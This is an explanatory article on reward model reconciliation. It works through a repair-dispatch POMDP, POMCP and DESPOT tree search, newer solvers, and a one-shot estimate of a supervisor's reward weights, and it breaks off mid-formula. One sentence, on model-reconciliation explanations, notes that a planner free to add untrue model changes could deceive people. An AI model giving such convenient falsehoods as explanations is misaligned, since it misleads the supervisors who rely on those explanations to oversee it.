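# Explaining a robot's behaviour by reconciling its reward model with a person's, using POMDP tree search

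## How a robot's rewards can differ from what a person assumes

Reward model reconciliation is a technique for explaining an automated planner's decisions to the person who supervises it. The planner has a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and it picks the actions with the highest expected total over time. The supervisor also has a view of which outcomes matter and how much. Where that view differs from the reward function, a sound plan can look like a mistake, and the supervisor may stop trusting or using the system. In *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search*, Kraske, Saksena and colleagues (2023) proposed estimating this difference and telling the supervisor about it. Their work belongs to explainable planning, the branch of explainable AI concerned with systems that reason over an explicit model of their task. Much of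 this literature is about robots, but the planner can be any software that chooses actions in sequence. In the example that follows, it is dispatch software whose recommendations a person approves.

### The repair-dispatch problem

A firm maintains the heating, ventilation and air conditioning at three locations and employs two repairpeople. At each of the problem's 16 timesteps, a location either works ("ok") or has a mechanical, electrical or coolant fault. A working location stays ok with probability 0.7 and develops each kind of fault with probability 0.1. A fault persists until somebody repairs it, which is possible only when the customer is at home. The planner has data on the customers' availability over a window of five timesteps, but it does not observe the faults directly. It receives a noisy reading from each location, with probabilities set by Kraske and colleagues.

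| True status | Repairperson 1 fixes it | Repairperson 2 fixes it | Reads "ok" | Reads "mechanical" | Reads "electrical" | Reads "coolant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ok | – | – | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mechanical | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Electrical | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Coolant | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The firm pays a penalty of 250 for a fault that has lasted three timesteps at location 1, and 125 for one at location 2 or 3. Sending out repairperson 1 costs a wage of 5, and repairperson 2 a wage of 4. Wages are therefore small compared with penalties, and avoiding one penalty at location 1 saves enough to send out both people 27 times.

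The *state* is everything that affects what happens next: each location's status, when that status last changed, the availabilities and the current timestep. This definition gives 2³⁷ combinations, about 137 billion, although many could never occur (for example, a fault cannot have begun in the future). An *action* is a pair of destinations, one for each repairperson. For example, (2, 1) sends repairperson 1 to location 2 and repairperson 2 to location 1. A 0 keeps that person at home, so there are 16 possible actions.

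The reward function has two parts. *Reward features*, written β, are the things that it scores, and *reward weights*, written φ, set how much each of them counts:

R(s, a) = φ · β(s, a)

Here s is the state, a is the action, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The repair problem has five features, one penalty for each location and one wage for each repairperson. The features include the amounts as negative numbers, so the first feature equals −250 when a fault at location 1 has gone unrepaired for three timesteps and 0 otherwise. The planner's weights are all 1. If it sends out both repairpeople when only the location 1 penalty applies, the reward is −250 − 5 − 4 = −259. A person who gave the first feature a weight of 0.5 would calculate the reward as −134, in effect treating location 1 as no more important than the other two.

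### From rewards to decisions

A robot has to consider later rewards as well as the immediate one, because a repair made now prevents a penalty later. The standard framework for such problems is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* gives the action to take in each state. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

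The *action value*, or Q-value, measures one choice within such a plan. It is the total reward expected from taking an action now and continuing well afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the best total obtainable from s′ onward. The weights φ affect both R and V, so two parties who agree on every probability in the repair problem can rank the 16 actions differently only because their weights differ.

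In an MDP, the planner always has access to the current state. The dispatcher does not, so its problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), which extends an MDP with a set of possible observations and a function giving the probability of each observation in each state. The planner keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible states, and its policy maps beliefs to actions. Action values are defined as before, with a belief b in place of the state s.

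After each reading, the planner updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Suppose location 2 was certainly working a moment ago and nobody has gone there since. Before any reading, the probability of "ok" is 0.7 and that of each fault is 0.1. If the reading is "mechanical", the planner multiplies each probability by the chance of that reading, which gives 0.07 for "ok", 0.05 for a mechanical fault and 0.02 for each of the others. It then rescales the four numbers to sum to 1, which gives 0.44 for "ok" and 0.31 for a mechanical fault. "Ok" is still the most likely single status, although the location is more likely than not to have a fault. A second "mechanical" reading raises the probability of a mechanical fault to 0.64 and lowers that of "ok" to 0.11. A supervisor who looks only at the latest reading can therefore reach a different estimate from a planner that uses the whole history, even if both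 have the same rewards.

In a simulation by Kraske and colleagues, all three locations have faults at timestep 5, and the planner sends both repairpeople to location 1. A supervisor might well have sent one to location 1 and the other to location 2. This is an *action discrepancy*, a case in which the person would choose a different action from the planner's. The method infers the person's weights from such discrepancies.

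### Explanation as a change to the person's model

The idea that an explanation should repair such a mismatch comes from *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017). Earlier planning systems mostly justified their plans in terms of their own model, which helps few people other than experts who share that model. Chakraborti and colleagues start from two models, the robot's and the person's version of it, and treat an explanation as a set of corrections to the person's version.

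One example is Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To carry a block, it plans to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. A person who doesn't know that the robot may topple expects the same plan without the tuck, because tucking looks like a wasted step. Once the person's model includes the fact that moving requires a tucked arm, the robot's plan is the best available in that model too.

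The formal version concerns classical planning, where actions have certain effects and each has a cost. Write M^R for the robot's model, M^H for the person's, and π* for a plan that is cheapest in M^R. Let C(π*, M) be the cost of that plan when one evaluates it in a model M, and C*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The plan puzzles the person when C(π*, M^H) differs from C*(M^H). An explanation turns M^H into an updated model M̂ by copying facts from M^R. It is *complete* if

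C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂),

so that the person, using the updated model, can find no better plan. A *minimally complete* explanation is a complete one that makes the fewest changes. Since every change has to agree with the robot's own model, the definition excludes convenient falsehoods, and Chakraborti and colleagues note that a planner freed from this restriction could deceive people by the same means. The later book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) keeps essentially the same definition: an explanation is a model update after which the robot's optimal plan is also optimal for the person.

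A complete explanation can stop working when the person learns more. If the person in the Fetch example later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, but still does not know that tucking lowers it, the plan again looks wrong, this time because it seems to lack a step. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if no further true information can make the plan look wrong again. The shortest monotonic explanation for Fetch states that tucking lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso.

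### Why not hand over the whole model?

The simplest complete explanation is a list of every difference between the two models. It needs no search, and it remains valid whatever the person learns later. To compare its length with that of minimally complete explanations, Chakraborti and colleagues deleted random parts of the action descriptions in three standard planning domains and used the altered versions to represent people's models. In BlocksWorld, the full list contained 10 differences, while minimally complete explanations contained 2 or 3. In Rover, the full list also contained 10, while minimally complete explanations contained 1 or 2. In Logistics, minimally complete explanations needed 4 or 5 of the 5 differences, so they were little or no shorter. No people took part, so the experiment did not test whether shorter explanations are easier to understand.

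Keeping an explanation short takes extra computation, because the planner must search through combinations of changes and check whether its plan is optimal after each one. On one BlocksWorld problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences between the models and almost two hours with ten.

Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, extended the framework to MDPs, where outcomes are uncertain and the robot may need to explain a policy instead of a fixed plan. The robot's model and the person's can now differ in their transition probabilities, reward function and discount factor. The robot explains its policy by telling the person its values for some of these parameters, which then replace the values in the person's model. Each set of parameters has a communication cost. An explanation is complete if the robot's optimal policy is also optimal in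 the person's updated model, and minimally complete if no other complete explanation has a lower communication cost. Minimality is thus measured by communication cost instead of the number of changes, which allows for some parameters being harder to convey than others.

A person watching a robot sees only a few sequences of actions, not the whole policy, so Sreedharan and colleagues give a second definition of a complete explanation, which covers only observed behaviour. An explanation is complete in this sense if, for each observed sequence, the updated model has some optimal policy that would produce it with a probability above a small threshold δ. The robot then doesn't have to justify what it would have done in situations that never arose. Such an explanation may not exist, because sometimes the person has seen an unlikely event.

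In the paper's warehouse example, a robot carries boxes from racks to a dispatch chute, and a new part-time employee wonders why it sometimes detours to its docking station. The station recharges the battery and is also where fragile boxes go for inspection. Explaining the robot's entire model would overwhelm the employee. Explaining only the facts about the detour can also fail, because knowing that the station recharges the battery doesn't help someone who thinks the battery is full.

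How far this applies to the repair problem is debatable. A table of transition probabilities for every state and action would need about two trillion rows, but the rules behind it fit on half a page, and there are only five reward weights. A dispatcher could show the supervisor all five. The supervisor could not tell from that list which weight lay behind a particular disagreement, and with fifty locations instead of three, that would be most of what the supervisor needed to know.

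### Two kinds of hidden information

A planner that has to explain itself may not know the state of the world, such as the faults in the repair problem, or the person's model, which nobody can observe directly. The term POMDP can be confusing here because researchers use the same mathematics for both kinds of uncertainty.

Chakraborti and colleagues avoid both difficulties by using a planner that knows the state and assuming that the person's model is available in the same format as the robot's, though they concede that in practice a robot would have to learn it. Sreedharan and colleagues keep the state visible but drop the assumption about the person's model. Their method learns from earlier observers which steps people find explicable, i.e. in line with what they expect. In *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, by Tabrez, Agrawal and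 Hayes, the system detects when a collaborator's model differs from its own and infers the source of the difference. The task is an MDP, and they build a POMDP around it to explain rewards to a person whose understanding of them the robot cannot observe.

Other work explains the behaviour of robots that can't fully observe the world, but doesn't estimate the person's model of the robot. Wang, Pynadath and Hill, in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, generate explanations from a robot's POMDP. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wang's 2016 work fills sentence templates with parts of the model, such as the probability of an outcome or the reward the robot expects. Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024), in *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, let a person draw an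 alternative route for a search-and-rescue robot and compare its expected results with those of the robot's policy. The method doesn't estimate why the person chose that route.

| Method | State hidden from the planner | Treatment of the person's model | What may differ between the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues | No | Given in advance | Initial state, goal, actions and their costs |
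| Sreedharan and colleagues | No | Learned indirectly, from people's judgements | Transitions, rewards, discount |
| Tabrez and colleagues | No | Inferred | Rewards |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Not estimated | – |
| Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg | Yes | Not estimated | – |
| Kraske, Saksena and colleagues | Yes | Estimated from one proposed action | Reward weights only |

The 2023 method is the only one in the table that handles both problems. It keeps a full probability distribution over the faults but produces a single best guess of the person's weights.

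### The assumption behind reconciling rewards

That guess is feasible because Kraske and colleagues assume that the person understands the reward features and differs from the planner only in how to weigh them. The supervisor knows that late repairs bring penalties and that repairpeople draw wages, but disagrees with the planner about how much each should count. The method values the person's preferred action using the planner's own belief, transition probabilities and look-ahead. It therefore assumes that the supervisor has interpreted the noisy readings correctly and reasons well about the consequences.

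Preferences do fit within the original framework. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) accepts that they can count as part of the model to be reconciled, although it favours letting people add constraints to a planning problem and see what changes. But preferences may not be the only part in dispute. Sreedharan and colleagues name two common reasons why a decision puzzles people, a wrong understanding of the task and a limited capacity to work out consequences, and the second has nothing to do with reward weights. Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg point out that model-based explanations in general also assume that the planner has found an optimal policy and that its own limitations are not the source of the confusion. In the repair simulation the planner is approximate and suboptimal, so a puzzled supervisor could be right to question its decision.

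A person's mistaken beliefs about the task can also look like different values. Suppose the supervisor thinks that repairperson 2 never fails, when the true success rate is 0.9. A second person at location 1 then seems redundant, so the supervisor sends that person elsewhere, even though the supervisor cares about location 1 as much as the planner does. A method that can adjust only the reward weights will still infer a low weight on location 1. Zhang warns in *Reconciling Model Discrepancies in Human-Robot Teams* that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed choices, can even return the opposite of what people prefer when they are biased.

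A person who knows the features can still overlook one when choosing. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) drops the usual assumption that people attend to the features in the same way in every demonstration. It fits one pattern of attention to a person's first demonstrations and another to those the robot later asks for, using the same reward weights for both. A supervisor who forgot the higher penalty at location 1 would propose the same dispatch as one who thinks the penalty is excessive. A reminder might change the first supervisor's mind, but the second already knows about the penalty and disagrees with it.

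## How tree search values an action when the state is hidden

To estimate the supervisor's reward weights, the planner has to compare the value of its own action with the value of the one the supervisor would have preferred. Kraske and colleagues estimate these values by *online tree search*, because the repair problem has about 137 billion combinations of state variables and infinitely many possible beliefs over them, too many to list in a table. From its current belief, the planner simulates sequences of actions and observations, carries out the action with the best results, and searches again after the next reading. Their search algorithm, DESPOT, resembles POMCP, which is older and simpler.

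### Updating the belief

The earlier example of a "mechanical" reading from location 2 applied Bayes' rule to a single location. In general, after action a and observation o, the probability of each possible new state s′ is:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum runs over the previous states s and gives the probability of s′ before accounting for the reading. Z(o | s′, a) is the probability of reading o in state s′ after action a, and ∝ means the planner rescales the results to sum to 1.

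Updating the belief exactly can take time proportional to the square of the number of states. The repair problem allows a faster exact update because each location develops faults and sends readings independently of the others, but a general-purpose planner cannot rely on such structure. POMCP and DESPOT instead represent the belief by a set of sampled states, called *particles*. Silver and Veness introduced POMCP in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*. To update the particles, the planner repeatedly picks one at random, simulates the action it really took, and keeps the resulting state only if the simulated reading matches the real one. In the location 2 example, about 16 of every 100 simulations would produce a "mechanical" reading. Of those 16, the location would be ok in about seven, with a mechanical fault in five and each other fault in two. Bayes' rule gives the same proportions.

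The procedure needs only a simulator, not a formula for the probabilities, but it can waste many simulations. If all three locations were certainly ok a moment ago and all three now read "mechanical", only one simulation in 244 matches the real readings. DESPOT avoids most of this waste by keeping every simulated state, weighting it by the probability of the real reading, and drawing new particles in proportion to the weights.

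### Why the full tree is too large

The root of a search tree is the current belief. One branch leaves it for each action, and each of these splits again for each observation that could follow, leading to a new belief. The planner works backwards from the ends of the tree with the equation

V(b) = max over a of [ R(b, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

Here R(b, a) is the expected reward under the belief, the sum runs over the observations, and the expression in brackets is the action value Q(b, a). The planner averages over observations because it cannot control them, and takes the maximum over actions.

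The repair problem has 16 joint actions and 64 possible status reports, since each of three locations can give four readings. Each belief leads to 1,024 others, so the tree has about a billion nodes at depth three. A planner cannot avoid this by searching a shallower tree, because a fault carries no penalty until it has lasted three timesteps. If the tree ends before then and has no estimate of what comes later, sending somebody to a new fault appears to cost a wage of 4 or 5 and bring no benefit.

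### POMCP: averaging simulated outcomes

POMCP grows its tree one simulation at a time. It starts each simulation by drawing a state from the belief, for example one in which location 1 has a coolant fault and the others work. The planner then chooses an action, and the simulator returns a next state, a reading and a reward. These steps repeat until the simulation reaches a sequence of actions and readings that is not yet in the tree. POMCP adds one node for that sequence and finishes the simulation with a *rollout policy*, a simple rule such as choosing actions at random. It then adds up the rewards and uses the total to update the average at every node on the path.

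To choose actions inside the tree, POMCP gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. It picks the action a with the highest value of

V(ha) + c √( ln N(h) / N(ha) )

where h is the history of actions and readings so far, V(ha) is the average total after taking a, N counts visits, and c sets the strength of the bonus. Suppose that c is 100 and the planner has run 1,000 simulations from the current belief. It has tried action (1, 1) 600 times with an average of −300, and action (2, 1) only five times with an average of −400. The bonus is 11 for (1, 1) and 118 for (2, 1), so POMCP prefers (2, 1) in the next simulation despite its worse average. When the time for planning runs out, the planner ignores the bonus and carries out the action with the highest average.

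Silver and Veness prove that, with a correct belief and a suitable c, these averages converge to the optimal values. The bias shrinks in proportion to log N(h)/N(h), but convergence can be extremely slow. Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016), in *DESPOT*, show this with a person who must cross a dark bridge of ten positions. Each step forward gives a reward of −1, and calling for rescue gives −20, minus 1 for each position already gained. The rollout policy calls for rescue immediately. A step forward followed by rescue therefore totals −22, compared with −20 for rescue at once, so most simulations rate walking as the worse choice. POMCP scored −20, while the optimal plan of walking across scored −7.4. The error came from POMCP's assumption about what would happen after the action, and it persisted through a full second of simulations per step.

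### DESPOT: one tree for a fixed set of scenarios

DESPOT draws K *scenarios* before it starts searching. Each consists of a start state sampled from the belief and a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, which determine the outcomes of all chance events. For example, if a location is working, a number below 0.7 could mean that it stays ok, and one between 0.7 and 0.8 that it develops a mechanical fault. Within a scenario, any sequence of actions therefore has exactly one outcome.

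The tree contains every action but only the observations that occur in at least one scenario. A full tree of depth D has on the order of |A|^D |Z|^D nodes, where |A| and |Z| are the numbers of actions and observations. A DESPOT tree built from K scenarios has on the order of |A|^D K. With 500 scenarios, the number Ye and colleagues used in most of their tests, the repair problem's depth-three tree shrinks from a billion nodes to about two million. Each further level still multiplies the number of nodes by the number of actions, so at depth ten the DESPOT tree would have about 550 trillion nodes.

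DESPOT therefore builds only the parts of the tree that could affect its decision, using a lower and an upper bound on the value of each node. The lower bound comes from simulating a *default policy*, such as always keeping both repairpeople at home, since the best plan can do at least as well. An upper bound can come from assuming that the planner can observe the faults directly, because extra information never lowers the best achievable value. In the repair problem, where no reward is positive, 0 would also be a crude upper bound.

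Each round of the search starts at the root and follows the action with the highest upper bound. If the action turns out to be worse than its bound, the bound falls and a later round tries another action. From the possible observations, the search follows the one that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty, taking into account how many scenarios lead to it. At the end of the path, it adds new nodes and then recalculates the bounds back to the root. The search stops when the two bounds at the root are close enough or time runs out, and the planner takes the action with the highest lower bound.

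The fixed scenarios create a risk of *overfitting*, in which a plan exploits accidents of the sample. After one status report in the repair problem, 500 scenarios are spread over 64 branches, or about eight per branch. After two reports there are 4,096 possible branches, and many scenarios will be alone in theirs. The planner can then choose the perfect response to that one scenario, as if it knew the fault and everything that was going to happen, and it overestimates the value of getting there. To counter this, DESPOT maximises

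V̂(π) − λ|π|

where V̂(π) is the average total reward of policy π over the scenarios, |π| is the number of decision points it contains, and λ is a constant. This *regularisation* makes the planner fall back on the default policy wherever too few scenarios support a more detailed plan.

Ye and colleagues tested the effect of regularisation with a treasure hunter whose vehicle has a 50% chance of severe damage on every move. A sensor reports the treasure's value, and the best decision is to stay put. With two possible treasure values, all 1,000 trees they built led to this decision. With 50 possible values, there were far fewer scenarios per observation, so about half the trees led to driving on. Regularisation raised the average reward with 50 values from −6.06 to the optimal value of 0. It made little difference in standard test problems with few observations.

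With one second of planning per step, DESPOT matched or outperformed POMCP on all the large problems that Ye and colleagues tried. In Laser Tag, where a robot chases a target using a noisy range finder, DESPOT scored −8.45 and POMCP −19.58. On the largest version of Rock Sample, where a rover collects valuable rocks, DESPOT scored 18.64 and POMCP 12.23, but Silver and Veness had reported 15.32 for their own POMCP program. Part of DESPOT's lead may therefore come from how the POMCP runs were set up and, in some tests, from DESPOT's better default policies.

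### How an action's value depends on the reward weights

These algorithms calculate action values for one set of reward weights, whereas reward reconciliation asks how the values change when the weights do. Suppose first that the planner has fixed what it will do after action a, for every reading it might receive. Call this continuation π. Because the reward is R(s, a) = φ · β(s, a) and the weights are the same at every step, φ comes outside the sum:

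Q(b, a) = φ · μ(b, a, π), where μ(b, a, π) = E[ Σ γᵗ β(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The sum runs over timesteps t, and E denotes the average over all possible outcomes. The vector μ is the *feature expectation*, which does not depend on φ. In the repair problem, it lists the expected total penalties at each location and the expected total wages of each repairperson. With a fixed continuation, an action's value is therefore a weighted sum of expected features, and it changes linearly with each weight.

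A planner that cares less about location 1 will also act differently later on, so the continuation does not stay fixed. The action value is the highest that any continuation achieves:

Q(b, a) = max over π of φ · μ(b, a, π)

The graph now follows the upper edge of a collection of straight lines. It is *piecewise linear*, with a bend wherever a different continuation becomes the best, and *convex*, meaning it only bends upwards. DESPOT's regularisation preserves this shape, because subtracting λ|π| shifts each line without changing its slope.

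An invented example shows why the bends matter. Suppose the weight of location 1 varies and every other weight is 1. After action (2, 1), continuation A leads to expected penalties of 100 at location 1 and other costs of 150. Continuation B sends more help to location 1 later, which cuts its penalties to 40 but raises the other costs to 200. After action (1, 1), the best continuation leads to expected penalties of 20 at location 1 and other costs of 210.

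| Weight of location 1 | (2, 1), then A | (2, 1), then B | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −250 | −240 | −230 |
| 0.75 | −225 | −230 | −225 |
| 0.50 | −200 | −220 | −220 |

At a weight of 1, the planner sends both people to location 1. Action (2, 1) becomes equally valuable when the weight falls to 0.75, if the planner switches to continuation A. If it kept continuation B, which was better at the original weight, the two actions would not have equal value until the weight fell to 0.5. A method that infers weights from these values therefore has to replan for each set of weights it considers, which Kraske and colleagues do with DESPOT.

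The gap in value between two actions is a difference between two convex functions, so it need not be convex. As a weight falls, the supervisor's action can become more valuable than the planner's and then less valuable again. If the search is unfinished, the estimated value can also jump where the true value changes smoothly, because the weights influence which parts of the tree the planner has built so far.

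If there are only a few candidate reward functions, one tree can hold values for all of them. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, did this for a robot that helps a person collect the items on a shopping list without knowing which list the person has. Their planner, a variant of POMCP, stores a separate human action value and visit count at each node for each possible goal, so that it can simulate what the person would do under that goal. The approach suits a short list of goals better than continuous weights, because even ten levels for each of the repair problem's five weights would require 100,000 values at every node.

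### When a gap between two values is only noise

Suppose that location 1 certainly has an electrical fault, the customer is at home, and the planner will send one person. Both repairpeople fix electrical faults with probability 0.9, so repairperson 2 is better by exactly 1, the difference in their wages. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance of a single later penalty of 250, whoever goes. Ignoring discounting, the total reward has a standard deviation of 100, and an average over 500 simulations has a standard error of about 4.5. If the planner estimated the two actions from separate simulations, it would rank them wrongly about 44% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 would take 40,000 simulations for each action.

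DESPOT has an advantage here because it tests both actions on the same scenarios. A random number that makes the repair succeed for one person would normally make it succeed for the other, in which case the later penalties cancel and leave the correct gap of 1. The penalties cancel less fully for actions such as (1, 1) and (2, 1), which send people to different places and so expose the firm to different penalties.

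Silver and Veness encountered this problem in their version of Battleship, where a player fires at hidden ships on a grid of 100 cells. Tree search performed only slightly better than simulation without a tree. They attributed this to small differences between the values of the actions combined with high variance in the results.

The available guarantees are much too loose to settle close comparisons. For a fixed policy, Ye and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − τ,

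V̂ ≥ V − M √( 2 ln(1/τ) / K )

where V is the policy's true value, V̂ its average over K scenarios, and M the largest possible total once the rewards have been shifted to be non-negative. Even if totals could vary by only 250, the price of one penalty at location 1, the margin for 500 scenarios and 95% confidence would be 27. The planner also chooses its policy after seeing the scenarios, and the error bound for that case grows with the size of the policy. Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Think Fast and Far*, bound the error of the action values themselves, for every action that their planner samples. The chance of exceeding a chosen error falls exponentially as the planner samples more states and actions, but the size of the tree grows exponentially with its depth.

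Choosing the action with the highest estimate introduces another distortion. If all 16 dispatches were equally good and each estimate had an independent error of 4.5, the chosen one would look about 8 better than it was. The supervisor's proposal was not chosen for its high estimate, so it lacks this upward bias, and the planner's action will tend to look too good by comparison.

The search may also have explored the supervisor's action very little. POMCP runs few simulations on actions that start badly, and DESPOT stops exploring an action once its upper bound falls below another action's. This does little harm when the only goal is to pick a good action. It matters more when a method needs an accurate value for an action the planner rejected, since that action's upper and lower bounds may still be far apart. Kraske and colleagues do not specify which DESPOT quantity they use as the action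 value. Searching below both actions for the same length of time would make the comparison fairer, and repeating the search with new scenarios would show whether the difference between their values keeps its sign.

Limited search depth causes errors that sampling more scenarios cannot remove. Ye and colleagues searched to a depth of 90 with a discount factor of 0.95, so rewards beyond that depth were weighted at less than 1%. The repair problem lasts only 16 timesteps, but a search with little time will explore many branches to a much smaller depth than that and rely on the default policy for the remaining steps. In Tag, a simpler relative of Laser Tag, replacing a sensible default policy with one that always moves north lowered DESPOT's average reward from −6.29 to −15.29 when the upper bound was also uninformative. With a better upper bound, the two default policies scored the same. Similarly,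 if the default policy in the repair problem keeps repairpeople at home, the search could undervalue any dispatch that leaves a fault for later.

### Solvers that have overtaken DESPOT

Several planners published since 2025 perform better than DESPOT on difficult problems. In *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning*, Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati (2025) present VOPP, which runs tens of thousands of simulations in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). They compared it with POMCP, DESPOT and HyP-DESPOT, a version of DESPOT that runs partly on a GPU. In one test problem, MARS, two rovers collect rocks and have 625 joint actions to choose from. In the other, a robot finds its way through a partly known map. The table gives average total discounted rewards over 200 trials.

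| Solver | MARS, 0.01 s per step | MARS, 1 s | Navigation, 0.01 s | Navigation, 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOPP | 31.1 | 58.8 | 8.8 | 11.9 |
| HyP-DESPOT | 14.3 | 47.9 | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| DESPOT | 10.4 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 8.7 |
| POMCP | −588.3 | 6.7 | −2.1 | −0.5 |

With one second per step, VOPP collected almost three times DESPOT's reward in MARS and 37% more in Navigation. Much of the difference in MARS comes from hardware, since HyP-DESPOT more than doubled DESPOT's score there. When Hoerger and colleagues gave DESPOT ten seconds per step in MARS, it scored 27.9, below VOPP's score with a hundredth of a second, but that run had only 20 trials and the confidence intervals overlap.

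Liang and colleagues report the largest improvement on tasks that require long plans. Their planner, ROP-RAS3, uses a very fast path-finding program to propose whole sequences of movements. They compared it with two versions of DESPOT that had learned such sequences in advance, running each method 30 times. In a short navigation task, ROP-RAS3 succeeded in 96.7% of runs and the DESPOT versions in 88%, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance. In a maze that takes at least 100 steps, ROP-RAS3 succeeded in 80% to 90% of runs and the DESPOT versions in none. This advantage may not carry over to a dispatch problem, which has no paths through space to propose.

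VOPP parallelises the planning method from Kim and Kurniawati's *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (2025). They prove that the method's loss depends on the average sampling error instead of the largest, and report that it considerably outperforms existing online planners on two large problems, including a helicopter emergency that takes about 150 steps. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) presents an offline method, which computes its policy in advance. In Laser Tag, it was the only offline method that could compete with online planners, including DESPOT, given three seconds per step.

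Replacing DESPOT with VOPP or ROP-RAS3 would change what an action value means. Both planners start from a *reference policy*, a rule that gives each action some probability, and penalise departures from it. In the version used by Liang and colleagues, the value of a belief is

V(b) = (1/η) ln Σ π₀(a | b) exp( η Q(b, a) )

where π₀ is the reference policy and η controls how freely the planner may depart from it. The result is a softened maximum. If two actions are worth −240 and −230 and the reference policy gives them equal probability, then at η = 0.2, the setting in their tests, the belief is worth −232.8 instead of −230. For a method that varies the reward weights, this has the attraction of rounding off the bends in the value graph. But the shift of 2.8 is more than half of a repairperson's wage, and it enters the value of every action that leads to such a belief. VOPP reduces the influence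 of its reference policy by updating it repeatedly, and finally ranks actions by a running score that accumulates over the updates. A gap between two of these scores does not measure a difference in expected reward, so an estimate of the supervisor's weights would need separately calculated action values.

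## Estimating the person's reward weights from one rejected action

A planner that can value actions under any set of reward weights can look for weights that would justify the supervisor's preferred action. Kraske and colleagues do this after a single disagreement. Their procedure takes the POMDP model, the belief at the time of the decision, the planner's action and the supervisor's preferred action, and returns one estimate of the supervisor's weights.

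Inverse reinforcement learning usually works from whole sequences of an expert's actions. Kraske and colleagues call their version "one-shot" and accept that its estimate is coarse, but the supervisor has to answer only one question, which matters if a dispatch is waiting for approval.

### The optimisation problem

Let φₚ be the planner's weights, aₚ its action and aₕ the supervisor's alternative. Q(b, a; φ) is the value of action a at belief b under the weights φ. The estimate φ̂ solves this problem:

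minimise ‖φ̂ − φₚ‖₁

subject to Q(b, aₕ; φ̂) ≥ Q(b, aₚ; φ̂) and φ̂ ≥ 0

The first line is the *L1 distance*, the sum of the absolute changes in all the weights. The constraint requires the supervisor's action to be at least as good as the planner's under the estimated weights. The weights cannot be negative, so they can represent a supervisor as indifferent to a late repair but not as preferring one.

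A solution always exists, because setting all five weights to zero makes every action worth 0. Those weights would describe a supervisor to whom nothing matters, and they are at a distance of 5 from the planner's weights. Minimising the distance finds a less drastic explanation if one exists.

The planner's action normally has the higher value under the planner's weights, φₚ, so φₚ breaks the constraint. The nearest weights that satisfy the constraint are at the boundary where the two actions have equal value. The estimate therefore describes a supervisor who is indifferent between the two dispatches, although the real supervisor preferred the one they proposed. It makes the smallest change to the planner's weights that could explain the proposal, but many larger changes could explain it too.

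The constraint compares only two of the 16 actions. Under the estimated weights, a third dispatch such as (3, 1) might be better than both, and a supervisor with those weights would then have proposed it instead. Ruling this out would require another constraint for each of the other 14 actions.

The supervisor's action can also have the higher value under φₚ itself, because the planner is approximate. This might show up if the planner searches longer when comparing the two actions than it did when making the decision. The solution is then φ̂ = φₚ, at a distance of zero. In that case the supervisor has found a mistake in the plan, and there is no difference in reward weights to explain.

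### Which weight the L1 distance changes

An invented example shows how the distance determines which explanation is selected. Suppose the two dispatches differ only in their expected penalties at locations 1 and 2, and that the planner would continue in the same way under any weights.

| Action | Expected penalties at location 1 | Expected penalties at location 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the planner's | 50 | 150 | 200 |
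| (2, 1), the supervisor's | 110 | 110 | 220 |

The planner's action leads by 60φ₁ − 40φ₂, which is 20 when both weights are 1. Lowering φ₁ to 0.67 closes this gap with an L1 distance of 0.33, and raising φ₂ to 1.5 closes it with a distance of 0.5. Mixtures of the two changes have distances in between, so the L1 solution changes only the weight of location 1. Minimising the straight-line distance would change both weights, to 0.77 and 1.15. Kraske and colleagues do not say why they chose the L1 distance, but a difference in one weight is easier to explain than small differences in several.

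The result also depends on how the designer writes the reward function. In the repair problem, the features contain the amounts of money and all the weights are 1, so the distance measures proportional changes. The designer could instead have used features that count penalties, with weights of 250 and 125. Closing the gap would then require lowering the weight for location 1 by 83 or raising the weight for location 2 by 62.5, and the L1 solution would be the second, smaller change. The rewards and the supervisor's proposal are the same in both versions, but the explanation changes from the supervisor caring too little about location 1 to caring too much about location 2.

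### The penalty for breaking the constraint

To make the problem easier to solve, Kraske and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty and minimise

U = ‖φ̂ − φₚ‖₁ + w L

where w sets the strength of the penalty L. In the published paper, the penalty reads

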